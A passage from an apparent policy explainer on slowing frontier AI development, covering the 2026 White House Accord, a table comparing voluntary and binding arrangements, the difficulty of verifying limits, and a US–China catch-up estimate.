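The government has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

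| Arrangement | Does it limit speed? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it bind newcomers? | Does it bind foreign rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary pledges | Only as far as each company chooses | Partly, if evaluators have good access | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | Partly, through auditors | No | No |
| Agreement between developers under an antitrust waiver | Yes, if they agree on a limit | Partly, if evaluators have good access | Only those that join | Only those that join |
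| Binding federal rule | Yes, if Congress includes a limit | Yes, if inspectors have legal powers and enough expertise | Yes, once their models are powerful enough | Only for what they do in the United States |

In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators were not getting all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that regulators could easily write a rule for risk reports that a determined company could not evade. Inspectors with legal powers could demand to see more, and the law could punish inspectors who passed secrets to a rival.

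Some limits are easier to check than others. An evaluator could confirm a waiting period from a company's records if the rule defined when training ends and which later uses count as research. The speed at which AI improves itself is much harder to measure. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model may look the same as one serving customers.

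This matters most for an agreement with China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times newspaper called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had a point, since Amodei also wants to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He thinks the American lead gives American companies time to be careful. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the side that is behind may race while the leader pauses. That side stops racing when it becomes more worried about catastrophe, but cutting off its chips does not have the same effect.

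An American rule could still slow American developers for some time before China caught up, even if China didn't agree to it. In June, the best Chinese model was about 8 points behind the best American one on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI had taken eight months to improve by that much. If a rule slowed American developers by a third and Chinese developers kept improving by 8 points every eight months, China would need about two years to catch up. It might need longer if its developers learn partly by copying American models, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing, because slower American progress would give them less to copy.
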